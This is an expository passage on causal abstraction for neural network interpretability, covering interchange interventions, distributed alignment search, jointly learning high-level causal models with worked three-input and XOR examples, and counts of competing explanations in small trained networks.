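# Learning a high-level causal model and its mapping to network activations at the same time

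## Causal models, abstraction and interventions on activations

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed system. For example, temperature and pressure describe a gas well without mentioning its molecules, because heating the gas changes both as expected from the motion of its molecules. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, apply the same idea to trained networks. The detailed system is the network together with its activations, the numbers its units take on while it processes an input, and the simple model is a short algorithm that a person can read. If overwriting activations has the effects that the algorithm predicts, then the algorithm describes the network's internal workings as well as its outputs.

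In most of this work, a researcher first writes down the algorithm, and a program then searches for the activations that carry its variables. A smaller line of work tries to learn the algorithm and its mapping to activations together. Both approaches use the same definitions.

### Two models and the maps between them

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each computed from certain other variables, its parents, by a fixed equation. Arrows from parents to children make up the causal graph. Unlike a table of correlations, an SCM supports interventions, in which one replaces a variable's equation with a constant and runs the remaining equations as before. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) attaches to each model a list of permitted interventions, because real experimenters can rarely perform every intervention. Its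 example is a room where one can unscrew the light bulbs but not switch them on.

The running example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the answer is True when (a==b)==(c==d), that is, when both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True and (A, B, C, C) is False. The obvious algorithm is an SCM with two intermediate variables: $Y_1$ is True if a equals b, $Y_2$ is True if c equals d, and the output $Z$ is True if $Y_1$ equals $Y_2$. Setting $Y_1$ to False on the input (A, A, B, B) changes the output from True to False without changing the input.

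A feed-forward network is also an SCM. Each neuron is a variable, its parents are neurons in the previous layer, and the weights determine its equation. The network is the low-level model, $\mathcal{L}$, and the algorithm proposed to explain it is the high-level model, $\mathcal{H}$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that networks are a favourable case because anyone with the weights can read and overwrite every activation exactly, whereas nobody can set the variables of a brain or an economy at will.

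Two functions connect the levels. The state map $\tau$ turns low-level values into values of the high-level variables. The intervention map $\omega$ takes a low-level intervention and returns the high-level intervention that it amounts to. The high-level model fits the low-level one when

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)})$$

for every intervention $I$ on which $\omega$ has a value. Here $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the network after the intervention, and Solve gives the values on which all the variables settle. The left side intervenes on the network and then summarises the result. The right side summarises the intervention first and then carries it out on the algorithm. Interventional consistency, a term that *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) uses for this commuting of interventions and transformations, means that both routes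 end in the same place. Rubenstein and colleagues stated the condition for models with random inputs, so that the two sides are probability distributions, and named the relation an exact transformation. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that an equation of this shape underlies most of the later variants, though they see no agreement yet on which variant suits which situation.

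Total blood cholesterol is an example of a bad high-level variable. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials gave conflicting results about whether it raised or lowered the risk. The present consensus is that the total combines LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. As Rubenstein and colleagues explain, two diets can raise the total by the same amount and affect the heart in opposite ways, so no equation for heart disease in terms of the total can be right for both. Better data on total cholesterol would not have solved this problem.

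### Which maps count

Interventional consistency alone does not rule out trivial solutions, in which a high-level model and mapping pass the consistency test but provide no specific information about the system they are supposed to explain. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with two unrelated SCMs. Each model has only one setting of its outside inputs, and the only permitted intervention is the empty one, which changes nothing. If the state map sends every state of one model to the one state in which the other settles, each model is an exact transformation of the other.

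Part of the trouble is that $\omega$ can be chosen separately from $\tau$. Beckers and Halpern give a stricter definition in which the state map $\tau$ determines the intervention map $\omega$. Fixing some low-level variables leaves a set of possible low-level states. If $\tau$ maps that set exactly onto the set of high-level states in which certain high-level variables have certain values, the corresponding intervention fixes those variables to those values. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no counterpart. Their example has 99 voters in three groups of 33 and a campaign that can air two advertisements, with $\tau$ adding up the votes within each group. Airing an advertisement is the same intervention at both levels. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no high-level counterpart, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters. They also require $\tau$ to reach every high-level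 state, which rules out high-level models with extra mechanisms that no low-level state could activate.

Most work on neural networks uses a special case called constructive abstraction. It sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable plus a leftover group that the explanation ignores, and computes each high-level variable from its own group alone. Geiger and colleagues break this into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values that make no difference. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, given some minor technical conditions, any abstraction that supports every high-level intervention is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes constructions that support every high-level intervention but don't split into groups. In a network, the separate groups give meaning to the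 claim that a variable is in a particular place.

Networks often spread one quantity over many neurons and use one neuron for several quantities, so no grouping of neurons would separate the quantities. An alignment map addresses this by re-expressing a layer's activations in new coordinates. One then assigns groups of these coordinates, instead of groups of neurons, to the high-level variables. The map is invertible, so it loses no information, and one can change a new coordinate and convert the result back into ordinary activations.

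### One interchange intervention, step by step

An arbitrary value written into a hidden layer may be one the network never produces by itself, and the algorithm does not predict its effect. Researchers therefore usually take values from another run of the network. An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations on one input, the base, with the values that the same part takes on another input, the source.

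Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to solve hierarchical equality, which makes each step easy to follow. Each object enters as a pair of numbers. Four neurons of the first hidden layer together hold the distance $p = |a-b|$, and the other four hold $q = |c-d|$. The rest of the network computes

$$s = |p-q| - (1-\epsilon)\,p - (1-\epsilon)\,q$$

with a small $\epsilon$. This score is above zero when exactly one of the pairs matches, which is the case in which the answer should be False. For concreteness, let A be (0, 0), B be (1, 0) and C be (1, 1), measure distance by adding up the differences in the two coordinates, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.1.

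1. Run the network on the base input (A, A, B, C). Then $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and $s = 1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so the answer is False.
2. Run it on the source input (A, B, C, C). Then $p = 1$, $q = 0$ and $s$ is again 0.1, so the answer is again False. Store the four neurons that hold $p$.
3. Run the base input once more, but overwrite those four neurons with the stored values. Now $p = 1$ and $q = 1$, the score is $0 - 1.8 = -1.8$, and the answer is True.
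4. Do the same to the algorithm. On the base input $Y_1$ is True and $Y_2$ is False. On the source input $Y_1$ is False. Writing that False into the base run makes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ equal, and the output is True.

The two agree, and this case is a fairly demanding test. Each input alone gives False, so if the four neurons had carried only the network's final output, swapping their activations would not have changed it.

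Geiger and colleagues run the network and give each activation pattern the value that $Y_1$ has on the input that produced it, so nobody has to decide beforehand which pattern means "True". If two inputs with different values of $Y_1$ produce the same pattern, the assignment is inconsistent and the abstraction fails. With three possible objects there are $3^4 = 81$ inputs, which gives 6,561 pairs of base and source for swapping either $Y_1$ or $Y_2$, and 531,441 triples for swapping both from different sources. The hand-built network behaves as the algorithm predicts on all of them.

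Trained networks seldom match a high-level model on every interchange intervention, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of these interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs. For a task with two equally common answers, such as hierarchical equality, guessing would give an IIA of about 50%. IIA compares only final outputs, so a disagreement about an intermediate variable lowers the score only if it changes the output.

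### Distributed alignment search

We don't know in advance where a trained network represents $Y_1$, and individual neurons may be the wrong place to look. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x and y" for inputs 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs True if their sum exceeds 1.8. The algorithm has one variable for each input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the algorithm two 1s, so it outputs True. In the network, the hidden values on the base are −0.34 and 0.94. Replacing the first with its source value, 0.60, gives a sum of 1.54, so the network outputs False. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs as coordinates.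 Swapping the first coordinate there and rotating forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs True. The algorithm does describe the network, and the first test failed because it used the wrong coordinates.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent, for a high-level model fixed in advance. Let $h(b)$ be the activations of the chosen layer on the base input and $h(s_1), h(s_2)$ those on two sources. DAS rotates all three with a matrix $R$, keeps the base's values in the coordinates that no variable claims, takes the coordinates assigned to $Y_1$ from the first source and those assigned to $Y_2$ from the second, and rotates back:

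$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h(b) + P_1 R\,h(s_1) + P_2 R\,h(s_2)\big)$$

Each $P_j$ keeps one block of coordinates and sets the others to zero. The network computes its output from $h'$, and the algorithm, after the matching swap, gives the target label. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, which falls as the network assigns more probability to that label. Training changes only $R$, while the network and algorithm stay frozen. The researcher chooses the layer and the size of each block by trying several.

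On a three-layer network that Geiger and colleagues trained on hierarchical equality, the algorithm with both equality variables reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first hidden layer. The best result from a search over groups of neurons was 0.60, so the rotation clearly mattered. By the third layer, the algorithm's score had fallen to about 0.50. A rival algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object stayed near 0.50 everywhere. These scores are the best of three runs on the training interventions, so they are somewhat inflated.

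Another algorithm, which stores only the left equality and computes the rest in its final step, reached an IIA of 0.99 in the same layer. This is expected, since it is the two-variable algorithm with one variable dropped. IIA therefore gave little basis for choosing between the two, and the researchers themselves supplied the preference for the richer one.

DAS uses only rotations, although its inventors note that any invertible, differentiable function would fit the definition. The restriction matters because, with no limit on the alignment map, some map will fit practically any algorithm to practically any network, which makes the test uninformative. Even rotations leave some of this freedom. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights that solve the task no better than chance. DAS could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders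 of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take the experiment as evidence that DAS cannot create new behaviour out of random structure. The result for large networks seems to weaken that conclusion, given how wide the layers of modern language models are.

### The usual order of work, and why one might change it

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the algorithm before looking for it in the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) present this approach as a three-step method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*: formulating a hypothesis as a causal model, searching for an alignment between its variables and the network's representations, and verifying the alignment with interchange interventions. They recommend using existing models from linguistics and cognitive science as candidates. They tested the method on a dataset of sentence pairs with stacked quantifiers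 and negations, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from the other. A fine-tuned version of the language model BERT got 88% right, and the interventions showed that it partly followed the tree-shaped reasoning of a logic for natural language. An older type of network got 46% right and did not follow this reasoning.

With this method, a hypothesis written down beforehand can fail, and when it passes, its variables already have names. But researchers have to come up with the hypotheses themselves, and there can be too many to test. Even three numbers can be added in three orders, each with a different partial sum as its intermediate variable. For ten numbers, there are 34,459,425 ways to reach the total by repeatedly combining two at a time, and each would need its own search for an alignment. In the hierarchical equality experiment, testing one candidate algorithm took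 54 trained rotations, covering six combinations of network width and block size, three layers and three random seeds. A researcher will test the handful of candidates that come to mind and can't say much about the others.

For some tasks, researchers have no candidate causal model. The dataset of quantified sentences was an unusually easy case because its makers had generated the labels with a program that was itself a causal model, so researchers had a hypothesis before the network existed. Nobody has such a program for judging whether a paragraph is persuasive or for predicting the next word of a novel. Lorenz and Tull connect abstraction to causal representation learning, a related field that also starts without a candidate model and tries to recover causal variables from raw data without being told how many there are.

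A hypothesis can also pass and still misdescribe the network. In a second DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues found a block of coordinates in BERT that behaved exactly like a variable for "this word entails that one", with an IIA of 100%. They then trained a further rotation inside that block and could split it almost perfectly (up to 0.98) into the identities of the two words. At that point, BERT had stored both words but had not worked out the relation between them. Geiger and colleagues caught this because they thought of a second hypothesis. Ideally, the search itself would find such alternatives.

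### The joint problem

To let the search do so, one has to move the high-level model from the things held fixed to the things one optimises. *Causal Abstraction* already has a graded version of interventional consistency: draw interventions at random, measure how far apart the two routes end, and average. There both models are given. The joint problem puts the high-level model under the minimum as well and adds a price for complexity:

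$$\min_{V,\,G,\,F,\,\tau}\; \mathbb{E}_{I\sim P}\Big[d\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)),\,\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega_\tau(I)})\big)\Big] + \lambda\, C(\mathcal{H},\tau), \qquad \mathcal{H}=(V,G,F)$$

$V$ is the set of high-level variables, $G$ the graph, $F$ the equations and $\tau$ the state map, which determines the intervention map $\omega_\tau$. $P$ is the distribution of interventions, $d$ a distance between high-level states, $C$ a measure of complexity and $\lambda$ its weight. DAS solves the special case in which $V$, $G$ and $F$ are fixed, $\tau$ ranges over rotations followed by a predetermined division into blocks, and $d$ compares only outputs.

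| Part | In hypothesis-first work | Left open in joint learning |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The researcher names them and their values | How many there are, and whether they are binary, many-valued or continuous |
| Graph | Follows from the proposed algorithm | Which arrows exist; five labelled variables allow 29,281 graphs without cycles |
| Equations | Usually simple logical rules | Any function of the parents; with three binary parents and a binary result, 256 rules |
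| State map | A search over groups of neurons or rotations | The same search, plus the number and size of the blocks |
| Intervention map | Follows from the state map | The same, if the method keeps to constructive abstraction |

The complexity term $C$ is needed because, without it, the network's own graph would be an optimal solution. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the identity is an exact transformation, so every network is a perfect abstraction of itself. Some methods learn the causal model and the mapping together, for instance by learning latent factors of the activations along with a low-rank causal graph over them. These methods differ mostly in what they use in place of $C$ and in how they restrict $\tau$.

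No method can give a unique answer, because some changes to a model leave all its predictions the same. In the equality algorithm, for example, the values of both $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ can be renamed so that True means "the pair differs". The output rule and the predictions under every intervention are unchanged. A model is therefore called identifiable up to a stated class of harmless changes, such as reordering, relabelling or rescaling its variables, if the data determine everything else about it.

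Whether they do depends heavily on $P$, which the researcher picks. Beckers and Halpern give two models with binary variables $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the first, $X_1$ causes $X_2$, which copies it. In the second, there is no arrow, and each variable has its own outside input. Suppose the permitted interventions set only $X_1$ in the first model and always set both variables to the same value in the second. The models then match perfectly once these interventions are paired. Beckers and Halpern's rule for deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$ rules out this pairing, because setting one variable is not the same as setting two. A learner that chooses its own intervention map is not bound by this rule, so it could include the arrow or leave it out and fit equally well.

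## Trivial solutions, worked through on a three-input network

A complexity term rules out using the network's own graph to explain the network, but much smaller models can be just as uninformative. A three-input network is enough to show this, and a reader can check every number by hand.

The network takes three bits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Its hidden layer has three units, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_3$ and $h_3 = 0$. The output is $h_1 + h_2$, so $h_3$ has no effect on it, and it ranges from 0 to 3. The eight possible inputs give 64 pairs of base and source. From its weights, the network appears to add the first two bits and then the third. A method that learns the high-level model and the mapping together should find the intermediate sum $x_1 + x_2$.

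Each candidate below has one intermediate variable and gives the right output on all eight inputs, so only interventions can tell them apart. The mappings are as simple as possible: one hidden unit, the whole layer, or a 45-degree rotation. Very flexible mappings, which can fit any algorithm to any network, are a separate problem that this section does not cover.

### Four models that pass and one that fails

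The most obvious candidate is a variable $Z = x_1 + x_2$ placed on $h_1$, with the output computed as $Z + x_3$. Take (0, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 0) as the source. Replacing the base's $h_1$ with the source's gives the network the hidden values 2 and 1 and the output 3. In the algorithm, $Z$ becomes 2, $x_3$ stays 1, and the output is also 3. The outputs match on every pair, for a score of 64/64, because both the network and the algorithm add the source's first two bits to the base's third.

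Now suppose the variable is a constant placed on $h_3$, and the algorithm computes its output directly from the three inputs. Swapping $h_3$ replaces 0 with 0, so nothing changes in the network or the algorithm, and the score is again 64/64. The unit doesn't have to be constant. If $h_3$ held a copy of $x_1$ but had no outgoing weight, a variable "$x_1$" with no arrow to the output would also pass.

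A third model sets $Z$ to the output itself, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and then outputs $Z$. Rotating the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to $h_1 + h_2$, which encodes $Z$, and another proportional to $h_1 - h_2$. Swapping the first coordinate gives the network the source's total, so it outputs the source's answer, as the algorithm predicts. The score is 64/64 because the output depends only on the total, even though 34 of the 64 swaps create a hidden state that no real input produces. For example, with (0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 1) as the source, both hidden units end up at 1.5, a value that neither unit takes on any real input.

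The last passing model copies the whole hidden state into a single variable, the pair $(x_1 + x_2,\, x_3)$. Swapping that variable swaps the entire layer, so the causal model and the network both give the source's answer, and the score is 64/64.

A wrong algorithm can fail this test. Suppose the algorithm computes $Z = x_1$, which is mapped to $h_1$, and outputs $Z + x_2 + x_3$. After a swap, the network uses the source's first two bits, while the algorithm uses the source's first bit and the base's second. The two agree only when the base and source have the same second bit, which holds for 32 of the 64 pairs. With base (0, 0, 0) and source (0, 1, 0), the algorithm predicts that the output stays at 0, but the network's output rises to 1. This happens because the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both give $h_1 = 1$ but have different values of $x_1$.

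| Variable | Location | Score | Swaps that change the network's output | Entropy (bits) | Table rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $h_3$ | 64/64 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | $h_1$ | 64/64 | 40 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Output | direction $h_1 + h_2$ | 64/64 | 44 | 1.81 | 12 |
| Whole hidden state | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | 64/64 | 44 | 2.5 | 14 |
| $x_1$ | $h_1$ | 32/64 | 40 | 1 | 10 |

All four passing models are true of the network, but the sum rules out more than the other three do. A rival network could produce the same outputs by adding the last two bits first, so that its hidden units hold $x_1$ and $x_2 + x_3$. It would also have an output direction and a hidden state that one can copy, and a constant would fit any spare unit in it, so the three recipes score 64/64 on the rival as well. But the variable $x_1 + x_2$ scores 32/64 on the rival's first unit and 24/64 on its second.

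### Entropy as a selection rule

Since the test leaves a tie, a learner needs some other preference. One natural quantity is the variable's entropy, the average number of bits needed to record its value. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the constant has an entropy of 0. The sum takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The output takes its four values with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so its entropy is about 1.81 bits. The whole hidden state has 2.5 bits, 1.5 for the sum and 1 for $x_3$.

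Preferring low entropy for the sake of a simple explanation selects the constant, while preferring high entropy to capture as much as possible selects the copy. The sum's entropy lies in between, so neither rule selects it. Forbidding constants and taking the smallest remaining variable also fails, because $Z = x_3$ on $h_2$ also scores 64/64 and has only one bit, but it merely relays an input.

Requiring that swaps change the output has a similar defect. It rules out the constant, because swapping it never changes the output. But 44 of the 64 swaps change the output for each of the two copies, compared with 40 for the sum, so a learner that maximised this number would again choose a copy.

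The full copy is the wrong answer because it is too specific, a problem philosophers have discussed under the heading of proportionality. Geiger and colleagues recall the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since a scarlet target would have had the same effect. Similarly, the copy distinguishes the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), although both lead to the output 1.

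### Counting the rows of lookup tables

Entropy measures only the variable, not the equations around it. A size penalty can cover both if one writes each equation as a lookup table, with one row for every combination of its parents' values, and counts the rows. The sum model needs 10 rows: 4 to compute $Z$ from two bits, and 6 to compute the output from $Z$ (three values) and $x_3$ (two values). The constant model needs 8 rows for a single table from three bits to the output, or 9 if the constant itself gets a row. The penalty favors the constant model either way, because with so few inputs, listing all the answers takes fewer rows than breaking the calculation into steps.

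With enough inputs, the order reverses. Suppose the network has six input bits, one hidden unit that adds the first three, another that adds the last three, and an output that adds the two units. A model with both partial sums needs 8 rows for each sum and $4 \times 4 = 16$ for the output, 32 in total. The constant model needs $2^6 = 64$ rows, the output copy 71, and the full copy 80. With four bits in two groups of two, the partial-sum model needs 17 rows and the constant model 16, so the constant model is still smaller.

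In the six-bit case, there are ten ways to split the bits into two groups of three, and all ten give a 32-row model that computes the right output. Model size therefore can't distinguish them, but interventions on the hidden layer rule out every grouping except the network's own. Any other grouping separates two bits that the network adds together, and exchanging their values changes the proposed variable without changing the activations.

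The same count favours the two-variable algorithm for hierarchical equality. With three possible objects, it needs 22 rows (9 for each of the two pairs and 4 for the output), while a single table needs 81.

This success depends on measuring model size by tables. If the penalty measures the size of formulas instead, it no longer favours the partial sums, because adding six bits takes five additions however they are grouped. The weight of the penalty also matters, because a strong penalty on model size favours variables that discard too much information.

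### Variables that are too coarse

A high-level model could compute its output from only $x_3$ and the parity of $x_1 + x_2$ (whether the sum is even or odd), with the parity mapped to $h_1$. When the parity is odd, $h_1 = 1$ and the output is $1 + x_3$. When it is even, $h_1$ is either 0 or 2, so for $x_3 = 0$ the network outputs 0 or 2, and no single entry in the model's output table is right for both. The best possible table agrees with the network on all 32 pairs whose source has odd parity and on half of the other 32, for a total of 48 out of 64.

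That is better than the 32/64 of $Z = x_1$, and the parity model needs only 8 rows, two fewer than the sum. If the loss is the share of mismatches plus a penalty per row, the parity model has a lower loss than the sum when the penalty exceeds 0.125.

The abstract invariance condition states what goes wrong. It applies to state maps of the constructive kind. Let $F_i$ be the low-level equations that produce the $i$-th group of low-level variables, $u$ the outside inputs, and $\tau_i$ the part of the state map that summarises group $i$. The condition requires, for any two settings $v$ and $v'$ of the low-level variables and for every $u$ and $i$, that

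$$\tau(v) = \tau(v') \;\Rightarrow\; \tau_i\big(F_i(v,u)\big) = \tau_i\big(F_i(v',u)\big).$$

If two settings have the same summary, the low-level equations must map them to values that also share a summary. Parity violates this condition because it merges $h_1 = 0$ and $h_1 = 2$, which lead to different outputs. Total cholesterol violates it in the same way.

A constant map can also be too coarse if it is applied in the wrong place. On $h_1$, it scores 24/64, because a swap is harmless only when base and source have the same sum. Geiger and colleagues give a two-variable version in which $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y = X + 2$. If the state map merges the two values of $X$ and leaves $Y$ unchanged, their construction of the high-level model allows $Y$ to be 2 or 3, whereas $Y$ is 2 in the original model's solution.

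Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, discuss how finely values must be divided when the low-level equations are unknown. The only grouping then guaranteed to satisfy the condition is a one-to-one copy, which merges no values. They give the example of a picture of an animal and the same picture rotated. Merging the two is harmless if the label says whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but wrong if it says whether the animal is lying on its side. To allow a coarser grouping, they supply knowledge about invariances, meaning changes to a group of variables that make no difference to whatever depends on them. In their example of three districts voting for candidate A or B, the order of the votes doesn't matter, so the eight possible patterns reduce to four counts.

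Because a neural network's equations are known, one can look up which values have the same effects and choose the coarsest variable that satisfies the condition. This rule works on $h_1$, where the values 0, 1 and 2 all have different effects, so none can be merged and the variable is the sum. On the whole hidden layer, however, the rule merges all states with the same total, and the result is the output copy. On $h_3$ the result is the constant. The rule determines the right values for a variable only after its units have been chosen. Kroeger and colleagues take that grouping as given in most applications, but a joint learner has to find it.

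### Projected abstractions

The condition is often hard to satisfy, and *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes a way to do without it. Its projected abstractions keep the coarse variable and move the lost detail into a random term. Setting a high-level variable then corresponds to a soft intervention instead of a single low-level intervention. The soft intervention draws a low-level value at random from all those that the state map merges into the chosen high-level value, with probabilities conditional on the variable's parents.

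One example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to an approved claim with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. An analyst merges plans 1 and 2 into one category, "cheap". The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and the second company does the reverse. Setting the plan to "cheap" therefore gives an approval probability of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

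In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The coarse model needs an additional arrow from company to approval, because knowing the company helps to guess what "cheap" meant. Xia and Bareinboim prove that such arrows are necessary and test this on coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit influences the image, the image determines a colour label, and the high-level variable records only whether the image is light or dark. A model trained without the extra arrow could not learn the right answer however much data it received. With the arrow, the error fell as the data grew, and it was lower than for a model trained on the full images. An arrow in a graph learned from a network can therefore result from a coarse variable and need not indicate a separate route through the network.

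The method is simple to apply to parity if the high-level model leaves out $x_1$ and $x_2$. Setting the parity to even then means drawing $h_1$ as 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the output is $x_3$ or $x_3 + 2$. The network's outputs have exactly this distribution over many sources with even parity. On individual pairs, the random draw matches the network 48 times out of 64 on average, the same as the best fixed table.

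If $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay in the model, the formula fails because they determine $h_1$ completely. On the input (0, 0, 1), setting the parity to odd would require the probabilities of $h_1$ given that the parity is odd and both bits are 0, but the parity can't be odd when both bits are 0. The same happens for every intervention that changes the parity. This problem doesn't arise in the insurance model because its companies choose plans at random, but the hidden activations of an ordinary feed-forward network are not random once the input is fixed.

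Xia and Bareinboim also prove that their construction is consistent with the low-level model for any state map, however coarse, that assigns each high-level variable its own group. In a second image experiment, an earlier method needed a 16-dimensional representation to generate digits correctly under interventions and failed with a single bit. The projected version succeeded with a single bit because it sampled the missing detail from the low-level distribution.

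Allowing randomness in the high-level model is useful for estimating causal effects but awkward for explaining a network. In the three-input example, one could replace $h_1$ with a constant and describe the output as $x_3$ plus a random number that is 0, 1 or 2. This model is also consistent under the relaxed definition. A learner that uses projected abstractions therefore has to penalize randomness, for instance by the uncertainty that remains about the output once the high-level variables are known. That uncertainty is 1.5 bits for the constant, 0.5 bits for parity and 0 bits for the sum.

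## Counting every explanation of a small network

The ties in the three-input example came from a hand-built network and hand-picked models, so they don't show how often ties arise in trained networks. If a network is small enough, a program can list every explanation, test each one and count how many pass. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for trained networks with two inputs and four to ten hidden neurons, to find out whether only one explanation passes the usual tests.

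### Two orders of search

An explanation of this kind has to cover which algorithm produces a behaviour and where in the network each step happens. Researchers can start with either question.

Starting with the algorithm is the order that DAS follows, with IIA as the score.

The alternative is to start with a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task without the rest. One removes neurons and connections, checks that the output stays right, and then asks what the remaining neurons compute. This approach uses two criteria. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree. Mapping consistency requires that, after each neuron's activations are labelled 0 or 1, a fixed rule such as AND determines each neuron's label from the labels of its parents.

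Both orders produce an algorithm and a location for each of its steps. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same strategy but differ in the algorithm or in the neurons that implement it. A coarse and a fine description of one mechanism are therefore not incompatible under this definition.

### The counts for XOR

Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly after training.

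For the circuit-first order, the program runs every possible circuit on its own and keeps those that make no mistakes. It then works through each circuit layer by layer, listing every logic gate that fits each neuron, given the gates already assigned to its parents. For the algorithm-first order, the program takes a formula for XOR, tries every assignment of neuron groups to its gates, and keeps the assignments with an IIA of 1. If the neuron groups of one mapping contain those of another, the program counts only one of the two. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and have at most three levels.

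In this network, 85 circuits compute XOR without error. They have an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms instead of circuits, they tested only two of the possible algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 mappings in total.

### How different the explanations are

With counts this large, some of the explanations may not really differ. Méloux and colleagues give enough detail to check this on another XOR network of the same size, which has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. They print all 24 interpretations of one circuit.

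Some of the 24 explanations differ in where they split a neuron's activations into 0 and 1. One first-layer neuron's activation is highest on the input (0, 0), lower when a single input is 1, and lowest on (1, 1). A split near the top turns the neuron into the gate "neither input is 1", and a split near the bottom turns it into "not both inputs are 1". The program accepts either gate because it allows only binary features. A three-valued variable for the number of ones would cover both.

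Others differ only in situations that never occur. One second-layer neuron has the parents "not both" and "neither". In one interpretation it computes the OR of the two, and in another it copies "not both". These rules disagree only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which no input can cause. If interpretations that label every activation the same way count as one, there are 6 instead of 24.

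An interchange intervention could distinguish between such rules, because it can take the two parents' activations from different inputs to create the missing combination. Mapping consistency doesn't use such interventions, which probably explains much of the gap between the two orders. In the same network, only 4 of the 56 formulas pass the IIA test, and those 4 have 12 mappings in total.

Apart from renaming, those four formulas reduce to two: a short algorithm and a padded version of it. One formula combines "not both" with "at least one". Another combines "both" with "neither" on exactly the same neurons, so it is the first formula with True and False renamed. The remaining two are also renamed versions of each other. They compute XOR in the second layer, much like the output copy in the three-input example, and then combine it with "at least one", which doesn't change the result. The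 location is still ambiguous, because "at least one" fits both the first and third neurons of the first hidden layer.

Some of the mappings in the printed list also conflict. Suppose the input is (0, 0) and the first neuron is set to the value it has on (1, 0). If "at least one" is mapped to that neuron, the short formula predicts that the output changes to 1. The padded formula has a listed mapping with "neither" on that neuron and "at least one" on the third, which predicts an output of 0 because the third neuron hasn't changed. The network can produce only one of these outputs, so the listed mappings can't all have an IIA of 1 as the paper defines it. The exact numbers of mappings may therefore be unreliable.

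### Larger networks, longer training and other tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two hidden layers of equal width, trained on one or more logic gates at once.

| Change | Algorithm first | Circuit first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | Median number of mappings rises from 8 to 3,700 | Median number of interpretations rises from 38 to 910,000 |
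| More gates in parallel, from one to six | Falls up to four gates, then no significant change | The same |
| Noise on the training inputs | No significant change (average of about 10 mappings) | Circuits fall from 52.3 to 28.6, but total interpretations rise from 107,000 to 285,000 |
| Training to a lower loss | Slightly fewer algorithms at a loss of $10^{-5}$ or below | No change, except that fewer pass when training stops very early |
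| Uneven mix of training inputs | No significant change | More circuits and more interpretations in total |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds because the program skipped circuits that keep most of the network. The medians for network size, however, leave out networks in which no explanation passed.

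The number of explanations grows with network size, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to explain a real model. Training a network on more tasks reduced the number, up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network with more to do should use its activations more efficiently, leaving less spare capacity for alternative explanations. A language model has far more than four tasks, but it is also far wider, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. Training seems to matter little, since networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

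They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers are too big to search, so they enumerated circuits only in the last part, which has layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. They found 3,209. If the first part has any valid circuit, each of these can continue it, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. The count covers only circuits and doesn't show that they compute different things.

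### Circuits in language models

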